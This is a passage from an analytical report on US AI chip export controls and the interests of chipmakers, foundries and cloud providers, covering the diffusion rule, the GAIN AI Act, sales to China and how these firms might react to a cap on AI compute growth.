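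The Trump administration later shared some of this concern. In November 2026 it required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirements did not restore the country allocations, so the administration evidently thought it could deal with smuggling without a fixed number of chips for each country.

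### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

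The companies had made all three points. BIS did not mention lost sales. On the day it dropped the limits on American chips, it also tried to discourage buyers from turning to Huawei by warning companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's.

BIS promised a replacement but did not produce one in 2025. It sent a new rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

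In the meantime the old rule was still formally in effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it meant to use its discretion. BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026, according to the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

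### Lobbying, allies and a new president

The rescission followed months of lobbying by chip designers and cloud companies, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*. Smith had called the rule "overly complex" and asked for a simpler one. Commerce later used similar language, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising "a much simpler rule", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The similarity shows that Commerce and Microsoft agreed, but officials could have reached that view on their own.

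The change of president probably mattered more. Oracle had attacked the draft twice while Biden was in office, and his officials issued the rule anyway. The industry made much the same arguments to Trump's officials, who accepted them. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, presented the decision as a rejection of the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) described the decision as unsurprising.

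The companies had clearly planned for the change of administration. Finkle praised Trump's first administration a week before the second began. Smith opened his post by agreeing with Vice President Vance and argued that the rule would make it harder to reduce the trade deficit. In February, Oracle published another appeal, *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), whose title plays on Trump's slogan "America First". Lobbying may have strengthened the new administration's opposition to the rule and supplied some of its arguments, but the administration already had reasons to undo one of Biden's last major rules.

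Foreign governments' contribution is harder to judge. BIS gave diplomatic damage as one of its three reasons, and according to Smith, the Polish government had complained. A new administration would have found such complaints useful whether or not they changed its mind. The complaints may have had more effect on the country allocations than on the security standards, which foreign governments had less reason to resent.

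BIS stopped enforcing the entire rule, even though Microsoft had wanted the government to keep the security standards. This outcome was closer to Nvidia's position, but it is also what one would expect from an administration that wanted a clean break with its predecessor.

### What carries over to a growth cap

The diffusion rule is an imperfect precedent for a growth cap because it mainly affected where companies could put compute. Nvidia could have made up for sales lost in Poland by selling more chips in Texas, but under a domestic growth cap it would need buyers with other uses for the chips.

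Nvidia opposed the rule more strongly than one would expect if sellers cared only about lost sales, since the rule mainly moved sales from one country to another. The company may have expected to lose more than it could make up elsewhere, feared that the government would tighten the limits later, or objected to officials deciding who could buy its chips. Finkle's complaint about "bureaucratic control" over how companies design and market chips worldwide best fits the last explanation.

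A growth cap would give Nvidia less reason to make that complaint, because the cap would regulate developers and would not require Nvidia to get a license to sell chips. So the strength of Nvidia's reaction in 2025 does not show how strongly it would oppose a growth cap.

Microsoft accepted security standards, conditions on use and stronger enforcement, but objected to fixed quantity limits. It might similarly support reporting requirements under a growth cap while opposing the cap itself. However, Microsoft also develops its own models, which gives it an interest in how a cap would affect its competitors.

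Oracle's Glueck suggested in his post that the government concentrate on very large training sites outside the United States. This resembles part of a growth cap, since officials would have to identify very large sites to enforce one, but it is not evidence that Oracle would support a cap. Oracle rents computing power to frontier developers, so a cap inside the United States could reduce its own business.

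In 2025 the companies argued that foreign customers would buy Chinese chips, but opponents of a growth cap would more likely argue that Chinese developers would catch up with American ones. Whether they did would depend on how much compute China had and whether it accepted a similar limit. The debate over Huawei's exports offers little evidence on either.

Opponents of a growth cap could also make a national security argument that did not apply to the diffusion rule. Biden's officials defended the rule as a way to preserve America's lead, but a cap on American developers could reduce that lead, at least if China did not limit its own developers. The cap's supporters would have to show that slower development was worth the risk. However, a domestic cap would not place allies such as Poland in a lower group, so opponents would lose one of their most effective arguments from 2025.

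A growth cap could use some of the diffusion rule's methods. The twice-yearly chip reports would help an inspector estimate how much compute a company had. The 10^26 threshold and the 25% allowance for further training are one way to legally distinguish training frontier models from other work. Nobody knows how well these methods would have worked, because BIS never enforced them.

BIS gave companies 120 days to prepare for the rule, and a new president took office within the first week. His officials could then set the rule aside with a press release. A growth cap that an agency adopted on its own authority could end the same way. If Congress wrote the cap into law, it would be harder to repeal, though an administration that disliked it might still enforce it weakly.

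## Later export disputes in which chipmakers and cloud providers disagreed

Chip designers and cloud providers had both opposed the diffusion rule, but by the end of 2025 they disagreed over another export limit, the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American buyers first claim on chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft, one of the buyers that stood to receive those chips, supported it.

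### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, first introduced the measure as a separate bill. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of it as part of the annual defense bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Banks and five senators from both parties reintroduced it as a separate bill in November.

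Under that November text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company needed a license to sell advanced data center chips to any firm based in a "country of concern". There are about two dozen such countries, including China. To get the license, the seller had to certify four things:

- It had publicly offered the chips to American buyers and given them at least 15 business days to ask for them.
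- It had no backlog of American orders for the chip, or for a comparable chip that relied on much the same production capacity.
- It could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog in the next 12 months.
- It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell in one quarter. American customers want 90,000 and Chinese customers want 30,000. Without the act, Nvidia might send 25,000 to China if buyers there paid more. Under the act, the Americans could take all 90,000, leaving at most 10,000 for China. Nvidia would still sell 100,000 chips, but it could no longer let the two groups bid against each other, and Chinese buyers who couldn't get chips might go to Huawei.

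The backlog condition could also reduce total sales. Suppose one American customer is still waiting for 1,000 new chips while Nvidia has 10,000 older ones that no American wants. If both types rely on the same production capacity, the unfilled order blocks the sale of the older chips to China, and they may go unsold. When chips are scarce, some American customer is nearly always waiting. ARI, an advocacy group that supported the bill, pointed out that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead.

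### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia said the bill was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*. It said the United States had always been its largest market and that it never left American customers short to serve others. It also called the bill another variation of the diffusion rule, which it dismissed in a separate statement as "doomer science fiction", according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025).

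The act would have meant little more than paperwork and a few weeks' delay for Nvidia if the company had no unfilled American orders. Any unfilled orders would have shown that American customers were waiting for chips, though not necessarily because of sales to China. Nvidia had a better argument about older products, which was that making the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, did not reduce the supply of its best chips. The act would have let officials dispute that claim each time Nvidia applied for a license.

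Huang said in December 2025 that the act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. His claim makes more sense as a statement about Nvidia's prospects, because the diffusion rule left an existing ban on China roughly as it was, whereas the act threatened sales that Nvidia hoped to win back. It is hard to accept as a statement about total exports, since the diffusion rule limited sales to most of the world.

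*Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, gives more specific objections, both of them fair. The definition of a backlog depends on what counts as a standard delivery time, which companies and officials could judge differently. A problem at a foundry could also create a backlog that no chip designer could have predicted.

Brookings also argued that public notices would push down the price of American chips, because buyers and foreign competitors would learn about pending deals. The November text limited that risk because it did not require sellers to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery dates or prices. A Chinese buyer would still know that an American buyer could take the chips at the last moment, so it might offer less.

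### What Microsoft and Amazon could gain

The evidence of support is firmer for Microsoft than for Amazon. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the act. Citing unnamed sources, it also reported that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Anthropic was also in favor, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Reuters repeated the story in *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* but could not immediately verify it.

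The Journal called this "a rare split" between Nvidia and two of its biggest customers, as quoted in *Daily* by the newsletter chipbriefing. The most obvious explanation is that the customers wanted more chips, although Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said only two weeks earlier that the company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also thought power might be the bottleneck, and that the bottleneck might shift to chips at some point. First claim on chips is of little use to a company without the space or power to run them, but it could be useful insurance.

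An exemption in the bill may have mattered more. The Commerce Department could designate an American company as "trusted", which allowed the company to install chips in most foreign countries without certain export licenses. The company had to keep owning and controlling the chips, pass yearly checks, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. An American cloud provider with one million identical chips could have put up to 500,000 of them in a single country, such as the United Arab Emirates, where the diffusion rule would have allowed it 70,000.

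The act's supporters liked this clause, according to the market news site investingLive (2025). It also resembles a request Brad Smith made that July. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025), Smith wanted the government to let American companies export through a "trusted cloud, a trusted data center". A foreign cloud provider could not have received the same exemption.

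Amazon had little to lose as a chip designer either, because the priority rules did not cover chips that a company makes only for its own use. Google was in the same position but stayed neutral, so a firm's interest in the bill does not fully predict what it did.

### How Congress dropped the bill

The House version of the defense bill did not include the act, so the two chambers had to settle the difference. By 20 November, White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). On 3 December, Huang met President Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. By that afternoon, negotiators had left the act out of the defense bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

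Huang's meeting with Trump probably did not decide the matter, because the White House had opposed the act for at least two weeks. Nvidia's longer campaign may have helped shape that view, but the administration was also considering chip sales to China for its own reasons and had been collecting, or planning to collect, a share of the money. Nvidia and the president won, although Microsoft, Amazon and 77 senators' votes were on the other side. Supporters of tighter controls then turned to another bill, the SAFE Act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

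### The H20, the H200 and the case for selling to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's limits on chips for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for it anyway, which halted sales. In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China if the government received 15% of the revenue, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025).

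A payment like this costs a chip designer much less than a ban. At Nvidia's latest gross margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $10,000 costs about $2,500 to make. After paying the government $1,500, Nvidia would keep about $6,000. But the H20 deal brought in little, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. After meeting Huang that December, Republican Senator Mike Rounds said Nvidia was not selling any chips in China.

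Days later Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change formal in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge each license application for such a chip separately instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The exporter had to certify that the United States had enough supply and that production for China would not take foundry capacity from American customers.

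The administration had thus adopted a mild form of the GAIN AI Act's priority for Americans a few weeks after helping to defeat the act. The main difference was that Nvidia only had to vouch for supply in general, which is easier than letting American companies claim a particular batch of chips.

Huang's case for selling rests on competition. In December 2025, he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. He also said that Chinese buyers would refuse deliberately weakened chips, so Nvidia should offer them the most competitive ones it could. A year later, he told the Senate that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

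Amodei made the opposing case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many. He expected such systems as early as 2026 or 2027. After the H200 decision, he compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

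Some evidence supports each man's view. The Chinese technology company Tencent said in November 2025 that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, which counts against Huang's claim that restrictions had not slowed China. But in the same week another Chinese company, Baidu, announced two AI chips of its own, for release in 2026 and 2027. Export limits could slow Chinese AI developers for several years and also help Chinese chipmakers find customers.

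If the decisive AI systems arrive soon, as Amodei expects, the number of chips China has now matters more than who dominates its chip market in 2035. If progress takes longer, Huang's argument is stronger. Both men also have commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

### The draft rule that Commerce withdrew

Commerce drafted a replacement for the diffusion rule, then withdrew it in early 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, including close allies. In that respect, it would have gone further than GAIN.

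According to a document described in Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, officials considered asking foreign countries either to invest in American data centers or to give security guarantees in return for exports of 200,000 chips or more. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. A US official confirmed that a draft rule had existed but called all the reported discussions preliminary.

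A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine global dominance in AI with national security.

The investment condition could have helped or hurt Nvidia. Suppose a Gulf investor wants 200,000 chips for a data center in the Gulf and agrees to pay for another in the United States that uses 50,000 chips. Nvidia sells 250,000 chips, and American builders and power companies gain business. If the investor refuses the condition and buys from Huawei instead, Nvidia loses the whole order. An American cloud provider might have welcomed the foreign money or resented a new competitor in the United States.

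### Limits on renting chips to Chinese firms

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. But a non-Chinese owner of a data center in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

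A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to firms based in China or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster. That equals 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips or 200 of its B300s, based on performance figures from Tom's Hardware. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

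A Malaysian data center with 10,000 B300s might rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Its owner would have to obtain a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face limits on future chip purchases. The owner could instead cut the Chinese developer back to 200 chips and look for other tenants for the remaining 1,800. If it finds them, neither the owner nor Nvidia loses much. The owner of a site that mainly serves China, however, may lose most of its rent and cancel its next order from Nvidia.

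The rule therefore hurts Asian data center operators with Chinese customers most, and Nvidia to the extent that these operators cannot find other tenants. One such operator is Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains disputable claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, which adds to operators' risk.

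The rule generally exempts American cloud providers, but not their local competitors, from its separate license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. The exemption does not remove the limit on serving Chinese firms, so an American provider that rents them thousands of chips in Malaysia could also lose business.

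Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send formal comments, and the operators that stand to lose Chinese tenants have the most reason to object. Huang's Senate statement two weeks after the rule took effect did not discuss it. He said the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply, a much milder reaction than Nvidia had to the diffusion rule or the GAIN AI Act. But both chambers of Congress were investigating Nvidia by then, which made it a bad time to start another dispute.

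### Huang's Senate hearing and the 2026 defense bill

Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators asked him about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle Nvidia products into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

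Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He described new compliance staff and a technology for detecting smuggling, and asked for closer cooperation with the government.

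Huang also told the committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which is close to the stated aim of the GAIN AI Act. He seems to object less to that priority than to a law that would let American buyers or officials enforce it against him.

The committee was not reassured. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk to raise profits. Trump still backed Huang and had called him twice during his absence, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

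Scott also approved adding three export bills to the new defense bill that week. By 9 December all three were in the House's final version and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. Officials could still license the older H200 case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The other two are the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The package would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by firms such as ASML of the Netherlands.

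*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. The same approach had worked a year earlier. This time the smuggling allegations had united senators of both parties, and the president's support for Huang did not keep the bills out. Nvidia's interest in China had changed little between the two votes, so its influence evidently depends on more than how much it has to lose.

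### Lost buyers, extra supply and redirected sales

Microsoft's record is the best evidence so far that commercial interests shape these positions. In February 2025 it opposed the diffusion rule's limits on how many chips it could place abroad. Nine months later it supported a bill that would limit Nvidia's sales and make Microsoft's own foreign expansion easier. But the diffusion rule restricted friendly countries while the bill restricted China, so Microsoft could also have had sincere policy reasons for treating them differently.

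Nvidia opposed both, even though other customers might have bought most of the chips. Losing a group of buyers can hurt a chip designer even when total sales hold up, because fewer bidders may mean lower prices. If the shortage ends, nobody else will take the chips that China would have bought. Chinese developers who switch to Huawei will also write their software for its chips, which makes them harder to win back.

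A chip's destination matters less to suppliers further from the final customer. TSMC makes the same processor whether Nvidia sells it to Microsoft or to Tencent, and a memory maker supplies the same memory for it. Neither has much reason to oppose a rule like the GAIN AI Act as long as American buyers can buy all the chips. That would change if those buyers ran out of electricity or money, because the rule would then reduce total chip production.

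## Foundries and cloud providers: investment committed before demand arrives

TSMC may not mind which country its chips go to, but it has to care how many chips the world will want several years from now, because it pays for factories long before they produce anything. Cloud providers have a similar problem over a shorter period, since they sign leases and order chips before most of the revenue from customers comes in. Both, like the utilities that build power lines for data centers, have spent money on growth that has not happened yet.

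### Why a finished plant raises the stakes

Money that a company has spent and cannot get back is a sunk cost, and in principle it should not affect what the company does next. But a policy can change the revenue that the company still expects to earn from its investment, and the company may need that revenue to repay lenders.

Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build and $3 billion to run over its life, and its owner expects it to bring in $15 billion. If a limit on compute arrives before construction starts, the owner cancels the plant and gives up $2 billion of profit. If the limit arrives the day after the plant opens and leaves it with no work, the owner loses $15 billion of revenue and saves only the $3 billion in running costs, for a loss of $12 billion. The owner has six times as much to lose once the plant exists, so it would have reason to spend far more on lobbying.

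The example leaves out interest and assumes that the owner cannot sell the plant or use it for anything else. In practice, a cloud provider can resell some of its chips or find other tenants. But switching its machines off would save little, because Epoch AI estimates that operating costs are only about a tenth of a data center's yearly cost.

The timing of a limit therefore matters a great deal, because a company that learns of a growth cap only after building may have loans to repay and too few customers. Several years' notice would let it build less.

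### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC spent $167 billion on plants and equipment in the five years to 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). In January 2026 it planned to spend another $52–56 billion that year. In July it raised the figure to $60–64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In October it kept that budget but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The average analyst forecast for its 2027 spending is about $75 billion, according to a Bloomberg survey cited by Zhang (2026) in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

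C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts on the company's April 2026 call that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach high output. A plant that TSMC starts at the end of 2026 would reach high output between late 2029 and late 2031. Developing the manufacturing process as well brings the total to more than five years.

AI accounts for a smaller share of TSMC's revenue than of Nvidia's. AI accelerators, which include Nvidia's GPUs, made up a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or roughly $21–23 billion of $122 billion. Its broader high-performance computing category reached 66% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but that category also includes ordinary server processors and networking chips.

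TSMC's growth depends on AI more than its existing sales do. In January the company forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by 55% or more a year from 2024 to 2029, compared with about 25% for the whole company. In July, Wei declined to update the AI forecast, saying only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger". A growth cap would leave TSMC with most of its present business but threaten the growth it is now building for.

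Asked in January whether demand for AI was real, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it", and said that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning cloud providers, and had looked at their finances and the evidence that AI was helping their businesses.

In July Wei said he believes that each customer gives him a truthful forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." For example, three cloud providers may each expect to win the same contract, so their honest forecasts add up to three times as many chips as will be needed. TSMC therefore discounts the total. It also checks the progress of AI data centers, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether it would dip along the way.

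By October investors were worried about a slowdown, partly because of calls to slow AI development. TSMC replied that it had seen no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. It had sent a team to the United States to examine power supplies and data center construction. In late November, after AI shares fell further, a senior TSMC executive still said that short-term swings were not affecting the industry's growth, according to the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES.

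TSMC has an obvious reason to reassure investors, but its checks are serious, since it would bear much of the loss if it built too much. It checks whether customers can pay for the chips, house them and power them. These checks would not reveal whether a government was about to restrict how customers could use the chips.

### One cancelled order

A foundry with more orders than it can fill loses little when one customer drops out. Suppose it can process 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month, and customers want 120,000. If one customer cancels an order for 10,000, the foundry gives that capacity to customers who were waiting. It still processes 100,000 wafers, and its waiting list falls from 20,000 to 10,000.

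Two years later the foundry opens a new plant that raises its capacity to 140,000 wafers. It had expected orders of 150,000 by then, but a compute limit has held them at 110,000. The foundry still has to pay for idle machinery that could make another 30,000 wafers.

Throughout 2026, TSMC's customers wanted more than it could supply. Wei said so in June, in remarks reported by Wang (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, and the next month he called the gap between demand and supply "so big". A growth cap that took effect in 2027 might at first only shorten the queue. TSMC would lose more around 2029, if the plants now under construction opened and the cap was still in force.

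TSMC also has some protection. Its most advanced production lines make processors for phones and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and it has been converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one. It could probably find other work for part of its AI capacity, though perhaps at lower prices. The lines that package AI processors together with memory may be harder to reuse.

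Some of its announced spending is not yet firmly committed either. In July Wei added $100 billion to TSMC's planned investment in Arizona, bringing it to $265 billion, but would not give a schedule, because the timing depends on the market. TSMC could postpone much of that if a cap became likely. Stopping the nearly 25 construction projects it had under way worldwide in October would be harder.

A cap on AI compute might hurt memory makers sooner than TSMC. Wei said in July that TSMC does not suddenly raise its prices fourfold or fivefold when supply is short, because its customers could not survive it. He joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with about 68% at TSMC. A company that charges shortage prices earns less as soon as the shortage eases, even if it still sells everything it makes. TSMC charges less of a premium, so it would lose little revenue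 until it had no customers waiting for capacity.

These interests suggest that TSMC would resist a cap with several years' notice less than one that started next year. Unlike Nvidia, TSMC does not finance its customers or their customers, Wei told analysts. It therefore has no stake in which developer leads, and a cap that protected the leading developers would give it nothing in return.

### What cloud providers have promised, and what others have promised them

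The largest cloud providers spend far more than TSMC. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Sean notes that Amazon had also signed $165 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Amazon will owe rent on these even if it lacks customers when they begin.

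Cloud providers take these risks because customers have committed to buying computing power from them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft is the next largest buyer, at $70.9 billion.

These totals are rough. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including some amounts that are only upper limits, and its figure for Anthropic is well below the $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments in Anthropic's filing. But on any plausible count, two companies have promised most of the money.

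Some of the promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a "true-up" clause, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. Anthropic can leave those contracts if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can leave its Microsoft contract on the same grounds, and can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A growth cap would not obviously let Anthropic do either, because it could still lawfully use the machines for other work.

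AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contract value has no disclosed cancellation terms, so it is hard to tell how much of it suppliers could claim if OpenAI's plans changed.

A contract is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months from 30 September 2026 total $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The company could cover them for now, because it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit even before its stock market listing.

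OpenAI's position looks more stretched. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 8 October that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $50 billion a year. At that rate, its $730.4 billion of contracts would equal more than 14 years of revenue. The contracts run for many years and OpenAI expects to grow, but that makes its growth important to its suppliers too. If a cap made its models improve more slowly, and customers spent less as a result, OpenAI might be unable to pay for capacity it was still allowed to use.

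Investors may have noticed this dependence. They had been using a figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI's revenue, and most of the difference was due to accounting. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, the most of any company CNBC listed, while Oracle's fell 6% and Nvidia's 3%. But Oracle fell no more than the chipmaker Intel and the server maker Super Micro, neither of which mainly rents out machines. One day of trading also proves little, since other news may have moved the same shares.

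### Landlords with and without a model to protect

Oracle is the clearest case of a provider that depends on one developer. *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) reports that its backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay in future, was $664 billion in September 2026. If the backlog includes all of the OpenAI contract on AIStockWire's list, OpenAI accounts for about $300 billion of it, or about 45%. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026.

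A growth cap would directly bind only the companies that train frontier models. If OpenAI trained less, a provider that rents machines to thousands of banks, retailers and software firms would hardly be affected, but Oracle would be, because OpenAI has promised it nearly half of Oracle's future revenue. Neither Oracle nor CoreWeave has a frontier model of its own that might benefit if a rival trained less.

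Microsoft, Amazon and Google are in a mixed position, since each of them builds models and has invested in developers that rent its machines.

| Provider | Contracted AI revenue | Interest in who leads in models |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion, all from OpenAI | No frontier model |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion from all customers | No frontier model |
| Microsoft | About $300 billion, mostly from OpenAI | Own models; stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic |
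| Amazon | $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic | Own models; stake in Anthropic |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic | Gemini models; stake in Anthropic |

Some of the investments are tied to the supply of compute. When Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a timeline by the research site allmind.ai. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. It has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing power, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's shareholder, lender and supplier of computing power, and a delay in construction could affect all three roles.

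Google probably has the most to gain from a limit that held back other developers' training. Such a limit would help Gemini compete with Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would still owe Google its minimum payments until July 2033. But Google could also lose business as a supplier. Anthropic has arranged to use more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion, and it might not want to expand the arrangement further if it trained less.

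Microsoft and Amazon have less reason to want a limit on OpenAI or Anthropic, because they own stakes in those companies. They might welcome one that mainly affected Google. But a law would probably apply the same formula to everyone, so the companies would argue over details that could favor one developer over another, such as the base year, the size at which the cap starts to apply, and whether a cloud provider's own training counts.

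A limit on data centers would be worse for all three than a limit on training, because Anthropic pays the providers as they deliver capacity. If a construction moratorium stopped Microsoft from finishing a block of capacity, Microsoft would earn nothing from it and Anthropic could cancel it. Under a growth cap, Microsoft could finish the building, hand it over and collect the rent. Microsoft already faces delays without any new law. It told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

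Oracle and CoreWeave should also prefer a training limit to a moratorium, although a training limit offers them no advantage over competitors. A moratorium could benefit a provider that had already built most of the capacity it needed, since a shortage would raise rents. Companies with large backlogs are less likely to be in that position, because they probably still have to build much of the capacity they have sold. These are inferences from the companies' contracts and investments, not from anything they have said about a growth cap.

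### Renting training capacity for inference

A growth cap would give cloud providers little reason to fear for the machines they already have, because they can rent out spare training capacity for inference. In its stock market filing, SpaceX describes its Colossus deal with Anthropic as "monetizing unused compute capacity". The deal shows that another developer will pay for a site with spare capacity, although Anthropic can use it for training too.

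A growth cap would not require much conversion at first, because developers could keep using their present training chips for training and add some more each year. The difficulty would be with capacity that providers had ordered for training growth beyond the cap. How easily they could use it for inference depends on four things.

The chips in a data center rarely prevent a provider from finding a new tenant, but software can. Many companies already have software for Nvidia's chips, but a new tenant may have to adapt its software to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider with a building full of Trainium chips therefore has fewer possible tenants than one with Nvidia's. Anthropic's commitments cover all three kinds of chip, as inter.capital points out, so it can move work between them more easily than most customers can.

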